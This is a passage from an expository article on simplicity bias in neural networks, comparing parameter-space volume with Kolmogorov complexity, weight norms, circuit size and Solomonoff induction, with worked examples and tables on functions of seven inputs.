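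### Why a slightly weaker bias lets complex functions win

The networks with spread 8 were still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average volume. The average is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so even these functions had volumes of only about 3 × 10^−14. Functions with volumes that small are very unlikely to appear in 100 million draws, so the 10^25 estimate is also an extrapolation.

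A preference of this size is not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose that each of them has a volume proportional to 2^−αK, where α measures the strength of the bias. Then the total volume at complexity K is

$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total volume. If α is less than 1, the total grows exponentially with K. The table illustrates this for K from 1 to 128 bits.

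| α | One function at K = 1 compared with one at K = 128 | Share of volume with K of 32 or less | Share of volume with K above 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^38 times as likely | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10^34 times as likely | 1 in 870 | 89% |
| 0.65 | 10^25 times as likely | 1 in 13 billion | 99.96% |
| 0 | equally likely | 1 in 8 × 10^28 | almost 100% |

The networks with spread 8 roughly match the row for 0.65. With spread 1, the measured P(K) was nearly flat, as in the first row. Zipf's law describes the same balance, since it gives equal volume to each doubling of rank. The top-ranked function, the next two together, the next four together and so on each get about 1/128 of the volume.

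The calculation is idealised. The measured curves use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which stretches the top of the scale. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also objects to treating such a prior as a proxy for the universal prior.

Training data rule out most complex functions, so a prior that favours complex functions does not guarantee overfitting. A weak bias towards simplicity still causes errors, however, because a network can add exceptions to a simple rule. Suppose the true rule is simple and the network has seen 64 of the 128 inputs. A function that agrees with the rule everywhere except at one unseen input also fits the training data. Naming that input takes 7 bits, so the function is about 7 bits more complex than the rule. If α is 1, each such function has 1/128 of the rule's volume, and all 64 together have half the rule's volume. If α is 0.65, each has 1/23 of the rule's volume, and together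 they have 2.7 times the rule's volume.

The same calculation works for any number of exceptions. When α is 1, the true rule has more volume than all the functions with any given number of exceptions combined. When α is 0.65, the functions that get about 12 of the 64 unseen inputs wrong, an error of 19%, have the largest total volume. If training chooses among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their volumes, the network with α at 0.65 will usually overfit, even though it gives the true rule more volume than any single alternative of this kind.

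A bias can also be too strong, which makes complex functions hard to learn. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias of their networks much stronger than at spread 1, so their experiments don't test the effect of too strong a bias.

### Activation functions, depth and normalisation

The tanh results suggest that simplicity bias depends on the design of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many designs. Most of their networks took two continuous inputs and returned one number, so they could draw each function as a greyscale image. They measured a function's complexity in three ways, which agreed closely: how much of it consisted of rapid waves, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and Lempel-Ziv compression.

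The activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, mattered most. Almost all random ReLU networks computed smooth, slowly varying functions, regardless of depth or the size of the weights. Networks with smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, were similar, but their functions became slightly more complex with larger weights or more layers. This increase was far larger with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions.

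Other components shifted the balance too:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size.
- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low at any depth.
- Gating, which multiplies units' outputs by one another, raised complexity, even in ReLU networks.
- The width of the layers had no effect.

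Valle Pérez and colleagues found that, for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs, going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could express more of them. Adding further layers, up to eight, shifted the distribution back towards simple functions.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards slow waves over rapid ones. Its weights directly set the strength and position of each wave in the output, and random weights produced something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but it generalises so badly that it is practically useless. Having many weights and training them by gradient descent is therefore not enough to produce a useful bias.

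The typical complexity of the random networks also predicted what trained ones could learn. Three versions of one task based the label on the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three, but they generalised only when the divisor was 10, where the label changes least often as the sum increases. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once tuned towards higher complexity, but others still failed, so matching the complexity of the task is not sufficient.

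In a second task, both a coloured band and a handwritten digit predicted the label during training. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias learned the digit best.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the popular components were widely adopted because their bias towards simple functions gave researchers good results on real data, which often contain simple patterns. The follow-up study *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that this bias works very well on average but finds that other biases, produced by different activation functions, are useful for some tasks.

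### Transformers with random weights

Large language models are transformers. Their attention mechanism, which relates different parts of a text, tends to raise complexity because it multiplies internal values by one another. Their GELU units, layer normalisation and residual connections tend to lower complexity.

Teney and colleagues tested the combined effect on an untrained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave the model random weights and one random token (a word or piece of a word), then had it add the most likely next token until it had produced 100. They repeated this 1,000 times with new weights. The sequences were relatively simple on average, as Goldblum and colleagues had already reported in 2023. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. Some of the simplicity may come from always picking the most likely token, since this can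 easily get the model stuck in a loop.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a mechanism that could contribute. In an untrained transformer, the internal representations of different texts converge towards a common direction, which depends only on the random starting weights. As a result, the model gives some tokens probabilities that are orders of magnitude higher than others, almost regardless of the text. Such a model is close to a constant function, like "always 0" in the smaller networks. Traces of this preference survive extensive training and can distinguish two trained models that differ only in their random starting weights.

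The average complexity of generated text is much less informative than a prior over functions. These experiments counted individual functions only for tables with at most 128 entries. For 1,000 handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues used 20,000 draws from 10-layer networks to measure how volume divides among levels of complexity, but they could not measure the volumes of individual labellings. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process approximation to estimate the probability of a particular set of training labels for 10,000 pictures. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. None of these experiments measured the volumes of individual functions for a language model.

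A transformer with a bias towards simple functions can still learn complicated tasks. Each token enters the network as a list of adjustable numbers, called its embedding. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* cites Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings, left the rest of the transformer random, and found that it could still learn complex tasks. The embeddings might supply the complexity, while the rest of the network computes a simple function of them.

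Recent training experiments suggest that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than plain fully connected networks. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained both kinds to detect whether the number of 1s in a hidden half of the input bits was odd. The transformers did better when some training labels were wrong, but they did poorly when the hidden half was large, even with plenty of data. The fully connected networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers did poorly partly because they trained slowly, often failing to fit even the training examples in the time allowed. They also had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and used different training settings, so the experiment does not show that the difference came from their priors.

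## How does volume differ from the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights?

A network with random weights can compute a very simple function, even though a long list of random numbers is about as complex as a list can be. "The complexity of a network" is therefore ambiguous, and discussions of simplicity bias often confuse five quantities that can differ by millions of bits for the same network. Here w is one weight setting and f is a function. The last column gives rough values for the function "always 0" in a network with a million 16-bit weights, assuming this function fills 1/128 of the volume.

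| Quantity | What it measures | Value for "always 0" |
|---|---|---|
| K(w) | The length of the shortest program that prints one particular weight setting | About 16 million bits for nearly every setting |
| Smallest K(w) for f | The length of the shortest program that prints any setting that computes f | A few dozen bits, given the architecture |
| K(f) | The length of the shortest program that prints the outputs of f, by whatever method | A few dozen bits, given the inputs |
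| Smallest number or norm of weights for f | How few non-zero weights f needs, or how small their total size can be | 0 |
| −log2 P(f) | How many bits of a random weight setting f determines | 7 bits |

The norm of a setting measures the total size of its weights, for example by summing their squares. The volume argument concerns −log2 P(f), which we call the volume cost of f.

### A million weights that compute a constant

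A million 16-bit weights hold 16 million bits, so they have 2^16,000,000 possible settings. The average complexity of a random setting is at least 16 million bits, by a coding argument that the online primer *Kolmogorov Complexity* gives.

Fewer than one in 2^20 (about a million) settings of the weights can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the setting itself. If "always 0" fills 1/128 of the volume, then at most one in 8,192 of its settings can be that compressible. The all-zero setting is one of them, because it computes "always 0" and a short program can print it, but a random draw will practically never produce it.

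A function that fills a share 2^−1000 of the volume has 2^15,999,000 settings. Learning that a network computes this function gives us 1,000 bits of information about its weights and leaves the other 15,999,000 bits undetermined. At least half of the function's settings have a complexity of 15,998,999 bits or more.

The 1,000 bits can be concentrated in a few weights or spread across all of them. The function might fix 100 weights to ten bits each and leave the rest free. It might instead rule out 0.07% of the range of every weight, which comes to a thousandth of a bit per weight and 1,000 bits for the million weights. In that case, no small set of weights accounts for the 1,000 bits.

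Ordinary training starts from random weights, so a trained network's weights can contain a lot of randomness unrelated to its function. Methods that shrink a trained network by rounding or deleting weights replace the original setting with one that has a shorter description and computes nearly the same function, rather than compressing the original exactly. The size of the result, plus the length of the architecture's description, is an upper limit on the complexity of the new function, but it gives little information about K(w) for the original weights.

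### Getting the free bits back

Sending a network directly takes all 16 million bits, including the free ones. In bits-back coding, the sender uses the free bits to carry another message, so they don't count toward the network's description length. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the method to Wallace in 1990. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, used it to train neural networks.

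Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a training set, but only the sender has the correct outputs. They agree in advance on an architecture, a learning method and a prior P over weights.

1. The sender trains the network and ends up with a distribution Q over weight settings that work well, not a single setting.
2. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one setting from Q. The sender transmits this setting in full, using a code based on P, and then transmits the errors the network makes with it.
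3. The receiver runs the network, corrects the errors and now has the right outputs too.
4. The receiver repeats the training, obtains the same Q, and works out which random bits led to the chosen setting.

The random bits could have been a useful message, so the sender can subtract them from the bill. The expected cost of the weights is then

$$\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P. In the example, P is spread evenly over all 2^16,000,000 settings and Q evenly over the 2^15,999,000 that compute f. The sender sends 16,000,000 bits and the receiver recovers 15,999,000, leaving a difference of 1,000 bits, which equals −log2 P(f).

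If the two agree on the posterior as Q, spread evenly over every setting that fits the training data S, the cost is −log2 P(S). Valle Pérez and colleagues used this number to limit the error of guess and check. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of a network drawn from the posterior satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

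With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a volume term of 1,000 bits for the data, the error is at most 6.8%. Putting all 16 million bits of the weights into the same formula would give a limit indistinguishable from 100%. The unconstrained bits don't raise the volume-based limit, because in a draw from the posterior they carry no information about the training set.

Hinton and van Camp replaced the exact posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, whose mean and spread are adjusted in training. They minimised the total number of bits needed to send the weights and the errors. A weight with a wide spread takes fewer bits to send but makes the errors larger. Together, the bell curves usually cover only part of the region that computes a function, so the method overstates the number of bits implied by the region's volume. For example, a layer of 1,000 interchangeable units can be arranged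 in 1000! orders. If these orders correspond to separate regions of equal size and the bell curves fill only one of them, the result is 8,529 bits too high.

Hinton and van Camp also showed that if the sender fixes the precision of every weight in advance and codes the weights using a bell curve centered on zero, the length of the coded weights is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Adding this sum to the training error is the standard method of weight decay. They considered this description length crude because it ignores that some weights need very little precision, and they called coding those weights more precisely than necessary "a terrible waste of bits".

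Norm and volume can differ greatly in either direction. Suppose weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100. Requiring a weight to lie between 50 and 100 reduces the volume by only 2 bits (a factor of 4), although weight decay penalises such a weight heavily. Requiring a weight to be exactly zero adds nothing to the norm but reduces the volume by 16 bits.

### Relations between the five quantities

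Some of these quantities must be nearly equal. Suppose we have an architecture whose settings have n bits each, and a finite list of inputs. Let c be the number of bits needed to describe the architecture, the inputs and a few instructions. This number does not depend on the function.

A program for a weight setting w becomes a program for the function f that w computes if we add code that runs the network on every input and prints the outputs. So K(f) is at most K(w) + c for every setting w that computes f, including the one with the shortest program.

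The opposite direction needs a search. Start with the shortest program for f, then go through all 2^n settings in order, run each on every input, and stop at the first whose outputs match. This prints a setting that computes f, and the extra instructions take only about c bits. Hence

$$\left|\,\min_{w\text{ computes }f} K(w) - K(f)\,\right| \le c$$

The search could take up to 2^16,000,000 steps for a million 16-bit weights, but K doesn't depend on running time. The argument requires a finite list of inputs and a limited number of digits per weight. With infinitely many inputs, the program could never finish checking a single setting.

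The volume cost has only a one-sided relation to K(f). The coding bound from algorithmic information theory, rearranged, and the fact that f has at least one setting give

$$K(f) - c \;\le\; -\log_2 P(f) \;\le\; n$$

A function with a small volume cost must therefore be simple, but a simple function can have a volume cost anywhere up to n. In the earlier model with one binary weight for each possible input, "always 0" has very low complexity and every weight is zero. But with 20 binary inputs, its volume cost is 1,048,576 bits, the maximum.

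The smallest number of non-zero weights a function needs does not determine its volume either. In the single unit with 27 settings, "always 1" and "x1" each need one non-zero weight, but "always 1" has four times the volume. The functions "x1", OR and AND need one, two and three non-zero weights, yet all have a volume of 1/27. The exact counts depend on the coarse choice of weights in this tiny network, but no general rule makes the two measures agree in a larger one.

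### The shortest description or all of them

The search program above shows why K(f) and the volume cost can differ so much. K(f) depends only on the shortest description of f, while volume adds up everything that produces f. On a universal machine this makes little difference, though an online essay, *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argued at first that it makes a large one.

The essay considers functions that many different programs compute. If two 17-bit programs compute a function, K is 17 bits, but a random program is as likely to compute the function as if it had one 16-bit program. 256 programs of the same length have the same total probability as one program eight bits shorter. Ranking functions by their shortest program can therefore put the wrong one first. Suppose that one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. The shortest program has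 a weight of 2/32, but the other three have a combined weight of 3/32, so the prediction should favour 1.

Commenters pointed out a limit to this effect, and the essay now includes the correction. By the coding theorem (the online post *The coding theorem* gives a self-contained proof), the total weight of all programs with the same output is at most a constant factor times the weight of the shortest one. If many long programs produce the same output, a shorter program for it also exists. That program tallies the outputs of all programs and picks one out by a short code, much as the earlier listing program did with volumes. If this procedure had an overhead of 10 bits, the programs together could have at most about 1,000 times the weight of the shortest. This result applies to finite objects such as tables of outputs. For probabilities over endless sequences, the gap can grow slowly with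 the length of the sequence.

A fixed neural network has no equivalent of the tallying program. It would need a weight setting that makes it try all its other weight settings, count what they compute, and look up the answer. A universal machine can do this because any program can contain an interpreter for other programs, but a feedforward network performs the same short sequence of steps on every input and then stops.

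With evenly distributed weights, "the shortest setting" does not distinguish between functions, because every setting of the million weights has the same probability, 2^−16,000,000. A function with a volume of 2^−1000 has that volume because 2^15,999,000 settings produce it. With bell-curve weights, some settings are more probable than others, and the most probable is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Weight decay pushes training toward a setting of that kind, whereas guess and check draws a function in proportion to the total probability of its settings. The two methods can therefore favor different functions, even with the same data and prior.

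### Small norms in looped transformers

Weight decay favors small weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that, in a precise sense, small weights mean a simple function for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. In Musat's version, the context, which is the row of positions where the network stores information, also grows by one position after every step. The network can therefore run for any length of time with any amount of memory, and can imitate any computer program.

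The weights have constant precision, so each is a multiple of some fixed number δ and lies within a fixed range. Measure the size of each weight in units of δ, raise it to a power p of at least 1, and add up the results; weight decay corresponds to p = 2. Let N(f) be the smallest total with which any such network computes f. Musat's theorem is that, for very complex functions,

$$N(f) \approx \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

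More exactly, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The total for a network is at least its number of non-zero weights, and equals that number when all the non-zero weights have size δ. According to the formula, a function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights.

The first half of Musat's proof establishes the lower limit on the norm by turning a network into a program. Any unit with no incoming non-zero weights contributes nothing, so it can be deleted. If s non-zero weights remain, each weight matrix has at most about s rows and columns. The program lists how many non-zero weights each row contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to s. It then lists the column of each weight, which takes about log2 s bits per weight. The values need few bits because the precision is constant. With a fixed simulator added, the network has a description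 of about s log2 s bits. This description cannot be shorter than K(f), so s must be at least about K(f)/log2 K(f).

For the upper limit, Musat turns a program of n bits into a network. A constant-precision weight can hold only a few bits in its value, but its position in a large matrix can hold many more. The construction uses a square matrix with about n/(log2 n)² rows. Most entries are zero, and about n/log2 n equal δ. This allows at least 2^n patterns, so every n-bit program can have its own. Two counters, one for the row and one for the column, let the network read one entry per loop and write it into the context. A fixed part of the network then decodes the pattern and runs the program. The number of weights in the counters is proportional to the number of rows, so it becomes negligible compared with n/log2 n as n grows.

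The two halves match only for very complex functions. For a program of a million bits, the matrix in Musat's construction has about 2,500 rows and 375,000 non-zero entries, more than seven times the 50,000 that the formula suggests. Even at a trillion bits, the construction needs about twice as many non-zero entries as the formula suggests. A better construction might need fewer, but the theorem does not give usable numbers for small tasks.

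Musat concludes from the theorem that, with a weight-decay penalty of the right strength, the best possible solution compresses the training data about as well as the most probable function under a prior proportional to 2^−K(f). The right strength grows with the logarithm of the best achievable description length, which nobody knows in advance, though a rough estimate would be enough. The result requires the global optimum over all weights and network sizes, and the proof does not cover how gradient descent would reach that optimum.

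### Why random weights do not give the same prior

Musat obtained a partial negative result on whether a prior favouring small weights would give each function a volume of about 2^−K(f), as a match between the smallest norm and K(f) might suggest. The result concerns networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution, and it depends on the expected number of non-zero weights.

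If the average number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm vanishes, but if it stays finite, almost every network is useless because it produces no output. A network can produce output only if some internal coordinate receives a signal through one non-zero weight and passes it to the output through another. When a very large network has few non-zero weights, two of them rarely share a coordinate in this way. With a million weights, of which 100 are non-zero on average, the chance that the network ever emits a symbol or halts is at most 2%. With 100 million weights and the same average, it is at most 0.02%.

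Musat also found that, because of the logarithm, one can't skip the random draws and assign each function a probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while their probabilities would fall only as fast as some constant to the power −K/log2 K. The probabilities would add up to infinity, so no such distribution exists.

This is weaker evidence against the volume argument than it may seem. The case with many non-zero weights shows that random draws miss the settings with the smallest norm, but large volumes do not depend on those settings. In the million-weight example, nearly all the settings that compute "always 0" have large norms and are incompressible. Musat leaves open whether random weights of this kind give a sensible prior over programs, and contrasts the result with the positive findings of Mingard and colleagues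 for networks without loops. The result does show that one cannot infer a function's volume from the smallest norm of the weights that compute it.

The online post *Proof idea* outlines an argument that learning with a uniform prior over the weights of a transformer or recurrent network amounts to Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited computing resources. Solomonoff induction considers all programs and assigns higher prior probability to shorter ones. The post describes the argument as an early sketch that shouldn't be taken too seriously yet.

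### Circuit size in networks without loops

Most of the networks in the experiments on volume stop after a fixed number of layers, so a short program is of little use to them if it takes a long time to run. A short program can produce the first million digits of π, for example, but it performs far more operations than it has characters. Circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function, measures operations instead of program length.

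Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to the weights of networks with residual connections. The starting point is a sum over all weights θ_i:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|$$

Each term is the size of a weight multiplied by how strongly a small change in it affects the output. Suppose we delete connections at random, keeping the important ones more often and rescaling those that remain. By a rough calculation, keeping R_lin²/ε² connections changes the output by at most about ε on average. A network with R_lin = 10 would need 10,000 connections for an error of 0.1, whether it started with a million or a billion. These connections can be turned into a circuit of about the same size. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated measure of the same kind.

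Jacot also proves a bound in the other direction, by building a network from circuits. The two bounds do not match exactly. Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so a circuit of 1,000 gates might become one of about a million, ignoring constants. The network measure also requires the function to be continuous. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a small circuit, but its network measure is infinite.

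Unlike with an ordinary norm, a weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing to R_lin, whatever its value. R_lin resembles the volume measure in this respect. But R_lin is a property of a single setting of the weights, and Jacot minimises it over the settings that compute the function, whereas volume adds up all of them.

The result applies to functions for which halving the allowed error makes the circuit more than four times as large. Jacot shows that in this range an average of several functions is never much harder to compute than the functions themselves are on average. This might help prove that gradient descent can find nearly minimal circuits, but Jacot leaves that proof to future work.

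### Training for a short description

A developer could also try to minimise description length directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that suitable training objectives exist for transformers. As the transformer's time and memory grow, the minimum of such an objective comes within a constant number of bits of the best possible total, which is K(f) plus the bits needed to encode the labels given f.

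The proof sets up a transformer as an interpreter. Extra tokens in front of the input hold a program, and the other weights make the network run it. One version of the proof uses bits-back coding to count the bits needed to encode the weights. If a program fills only part of the space, the remaining weights are unconstrained and add no bits, because their distribution stays equal to the prior. A 500-bit program then takes about 500 bits plus a constant to encode, however much empty space follows it.

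This guarantee requires a short code for only one of the many weight settings that compute a function. Shaw and colleagues note that most of the others may have very long codes, so the objective might not be useful for comparing networks trained another way. Code length also depends on where a network stores its program. If the program is in the fully connected layers instead of the extra tokens, the number of weights in Shaw and colleagues' construction grows with the square of the program's length, and with standard compression methods every weight would add to the code length. Musat's measure avoids this because zeros add nothing to a norm.

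Shaw and colleagues tested a trainable version of the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They compared random starting weights with weights they had built by hand to compute parity simply.

| Starting weights and objective | Cost of the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ordinary training | not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
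| Random, description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built, description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution needs about 3,200 times fewer bits and is the only one that generalises well to strings of other lengths. The objective strongly favours it, but training from random weights did not find it. In a smaller network with a similar problem, the adjustable prior collapsed into a single bell curve. This made simple solutions appear to need many bits, which may explain part of the failure.

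The prior changes during training, so the two description lengths do not measure volumes under one fixed distribution, and their ratio is not the ratio of volumes used in the volume argument. The experiment still shows that training can end at weights with a much longer description, even when the network has a setting for the right function with a very short one.

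## Is "simple" here more than another word for "likely"?

The claim that training favours simple functions is a tautology if "simple" only means "likely". One can turn any prior P into a code by giving each function f a code word of log2(1/P(f)) bits, rounded up, so that likely functions get short code words. In the unit with 27 settings, "always 0" gets 2 bits, "always 1" gets 3, and the functions with a single setting get 5 each. If another unit had twelve settings for "x2 and not x1" and one for "always 0", the same method would make "x2 and not x1" the simpler function. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) conclude in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that one can read any prior as a bias towards simplicity.

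The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for cases where "simpler" only means "more probable". Suppose that each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is then more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". We could call the first hypothesis simpler, but this would only repeat that it is more probable. Occam's razor is a substantive claim because it defines simplicity independently of probability and then says that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The volume cost, −log2 P(f), measures only trivial simplicity, since it is calculated from the probability itself. The volume argument therefore needs a measure of simplicity that we can apply without knowing the volumes.

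If we measure simplicity independently of probability, the claim that likely functions are simple can be false. The map that Dingle and colleagues built from a random grid was strongly biased, yet its likely outputs were no simpler than its unlikely ones. We can also imagine randomly shuffling the volumes among all 2^128 functions of seven inputs. Zipf's law would still hold, and likely functions would still have short code words. But a learner with this prior would get about half of the unseen inputs wrong on average, whatever the task. Real networks do much better on simple tasks, so it matters which functions have the large volumes.

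### A short program on which machine?

Kolmogorov complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, but it depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine can change a function's complexity by up to a constant, which may be larger than the differences in complexity between the functions being compared.

Suppose a random table R of 128 entries has a complexity of about 128 bits on some ordinary machine. We can build a second machine that prints R if its program starts with 1. If the program starts with 0, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is still universal, but R now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the complexity of every other object rises by one bit. If "always 0" had a complexity of 10 bits, it now has 11, so R has become the simpler function.

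*Solomonoff induction*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, explains when the constant matters. The difference between any two fixed machines becomes negligible relative to the length of the strings as the strings get longer. But for any given string, we can find two machines that disagree about it by any amount we like. The experiments with seven inputs all concern tables of 128 entries, so the result about long strings does not apply to them. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related theorem by Leike and Hutter, which shows that a suitable choice of machine can give Solomonoff's universal prior any distribution over strings of a given length.

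Nobody would choose the machine with R built in. Carlsmith suspects that many discussions rely on "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures track it imperfectly. He does not want to assume this, and says it is unclear when the constants matter. The experiments avoid the worst of the problem by using a fixed, computable measure. The version of Lempel-Ziv complexity they use dates from 1976, long before anyone counted the functions that random networks compute, so nobody designed it to match their volumes.

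### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Mingard and colleagues see a resemblance between simplicity-biased networks and Solomonoff induction, since both rule out no hypothesis and penalise complex ones exponentially. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison is useful, or even meaningful. For any computable learning method, one can design a universal machine that runs only that method within a given time limit. Relative to that machine and limit, the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so counting as one does not distinguish neural networks from other learners.

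Sterkenburg also argues that an approximation loses the ideal's main attraction. Solomonoff induction eventually predicts every sequence that a program can generate, and no computable method can do that. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never learns this sequence. Moreover, the proof that Solomonoff induction succeeds requires only that the prior give each computable alternative some fixed positive weight, so it does not rely on simplicity.

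Sterkenburg accepts that the measured priors are interesting and possibly significant. He advises treating them as a starting point and asking which kinds of data such a bias suits.

This criticism does little to weaken the experiments, because they don't depend on the link to Solomonoff induction. Mingard and colleagues explain generalisation using a measured prior and a fixed measure of complexity, and their explanation predicts the main trends in trained networks. They left open in their preprint whether the link is superficial or profound.

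Ebtekar and colleagues defend a closer connection. They agree that there is no absolute simplicity, and replace it with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already consult. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can get it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine with an extra tape q that holds the available information. Their main theorem compares a universal predictor M^q, which can read this tape, with any rival μ_p that runs on code p:

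$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p:x) + O(1)$$

L is the number of bits needed to encode the data x using a predictor's probabilities, so lower is better. I^q(p:x) is the information about x that p contains and q does not supply. To beat the universal predictor by 1,000 bits, another predictor must contain about 1,000 bits of extra information about the data, and no short program can create that information from nothing.

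The theorem gives a good answer to which machine to use, because any machine the learner has access to can go on the tape. But it concerns an ideal that no computer can run, and it shows what prior would be good to have without establishing what prior a network has. For an untrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest only that common computing operations may shape the vantage point. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. They say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs. Sterkenburg's objection about approximations applies here too, unless someone specifies q for a network without first looking at its prior.

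### Simple functions with tiny volumes

For networks without loops, the bias cannot extend to every function that has a short program. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 work on single units, gave counterexamples in online debates about the volume argument. One is copying a string of bits from input to output. The program is trivial, but a fully connected network has no compact way to express "each output equals the input in the same position", because each output unit must select its own input separately.

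A pair of the 27-setting units copies two bits with probability 1/729, because one must compute "x1" and the other "x2", each with probability 1/27. The same pair outputs 0 and 0 on every input with probability 144/729. Copying each further bit requires another unit with its own required settings, which lowers the volume again, while the program for copying hardly gets longer.

Skalse's test case was a network trained to copy binary numbers, using only odd numbers as examples. It does not reliably copy even numbers. Odd numbers always end in 1, so the training data fit both "always output 1" and "copy the last bit". In the small unit, "always output 1" takes up four times as much parameter-space volume as "copy the last bit".

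Recognising palindromes is another of Skalse's examples. A short program can compare a string with its reverse, but a network needs a separate comparison for each pair of mirrored positions, and no single unit can check whether two bits are equal. An extreme example from the same debates is a function that adds the ninth "busy beaver" number, the largest number of steps a nine-state Turing machine can take before it halts. A few lines of code can define this function, but a network that computed it would have to be larger than the universe.

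Skalse gave an informal reason to expect simple functions to have large volumes. If a function has a small volume, nearly all the weights matter, so writing out the whole network may be one of the shortest ways to describe it. A critic replied that the function may have a much shorter description that has nothing to do with the network, as copying does. Skalse agreed that networks are blind to some functions with short programs, and thought it was important to ask which complexity measure best describes their bias. Another critic proposed smoothness, which would explain why networks fill in the gaps between known examples but not why they succeed at other kinds of prediction. Skalse pointed out that smoothness does not fit perfectly either, since copying is a very smooth function.

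Carlsmith prefers to count how many weights a network uses for an algorithm, which avoids having to choose a programming language. This measure would handle copying correctly, because copying a long string uses many weights. But as a measure of simplicity gets closer to the network's own weights, the claim that simple functions have large volumes gets closer to being true by definition.

The counterexamples rule out the most ambitious version of the argument, in which a network given enough data learns any rule that has a short program. Solomonoff induction has this property because a short program guarantees a high prior probability, but the one-sided bound for networks guarantees only that a function with a large volume is simple. The bound still helps to explain why training seldom produces a needlessly complex function when a simple one with a large volume fits the data. If training picks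 functions by volume, fully connected networks should be bad at copying, and they are. On this view, inventing a new architecture is partly a matter of giving useful functions larger volumes. Skalse mentioned units designed to make arithmetic easier to learn.

### Do different measures agree?

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that several measures defined without reference to volume give similar results. For functions of a few binary inputs, Mingard and colleagues list studies in which Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates well with the number of operations in a short logical formula for the function and with the density of boundaries between the function's two possible outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity, which measures how often flipping one input bit changes the output, correlates with other measures in transformers and in recurrent networks, an older type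 that reads its input in sequence. Sensitivity also correlates with the logarithm of volume.

Some of this agreement has a mathematical basis. Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which Mingard and colleagues mention, implies that if a yes-or-no function needs a polynomial of degree d, it has some input where flipping any one of at least √d bits changes the answer. Some of the agreement may be less informative, because all the measures rate constant functions as very simple and functions with only a few 1s in their tables as fairly simple. The measures could therefore correlate well across a whole sample and still disagree about functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

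They do differ on particular functions. The table gives two measures for functions of seven inputs. The Lempel-Ziv scores come from reading each function's outputs in the numerical order of the inputs.

| Function | Lempel-Ziv score | Flips that change the answer, on average, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Always 0" | 7 | 0 |
| x1 | 21 | 1 |
| x4 | 28 | 1 |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd?) | 91 | 7 |
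| A typical random table | around 150 | 3.5 |

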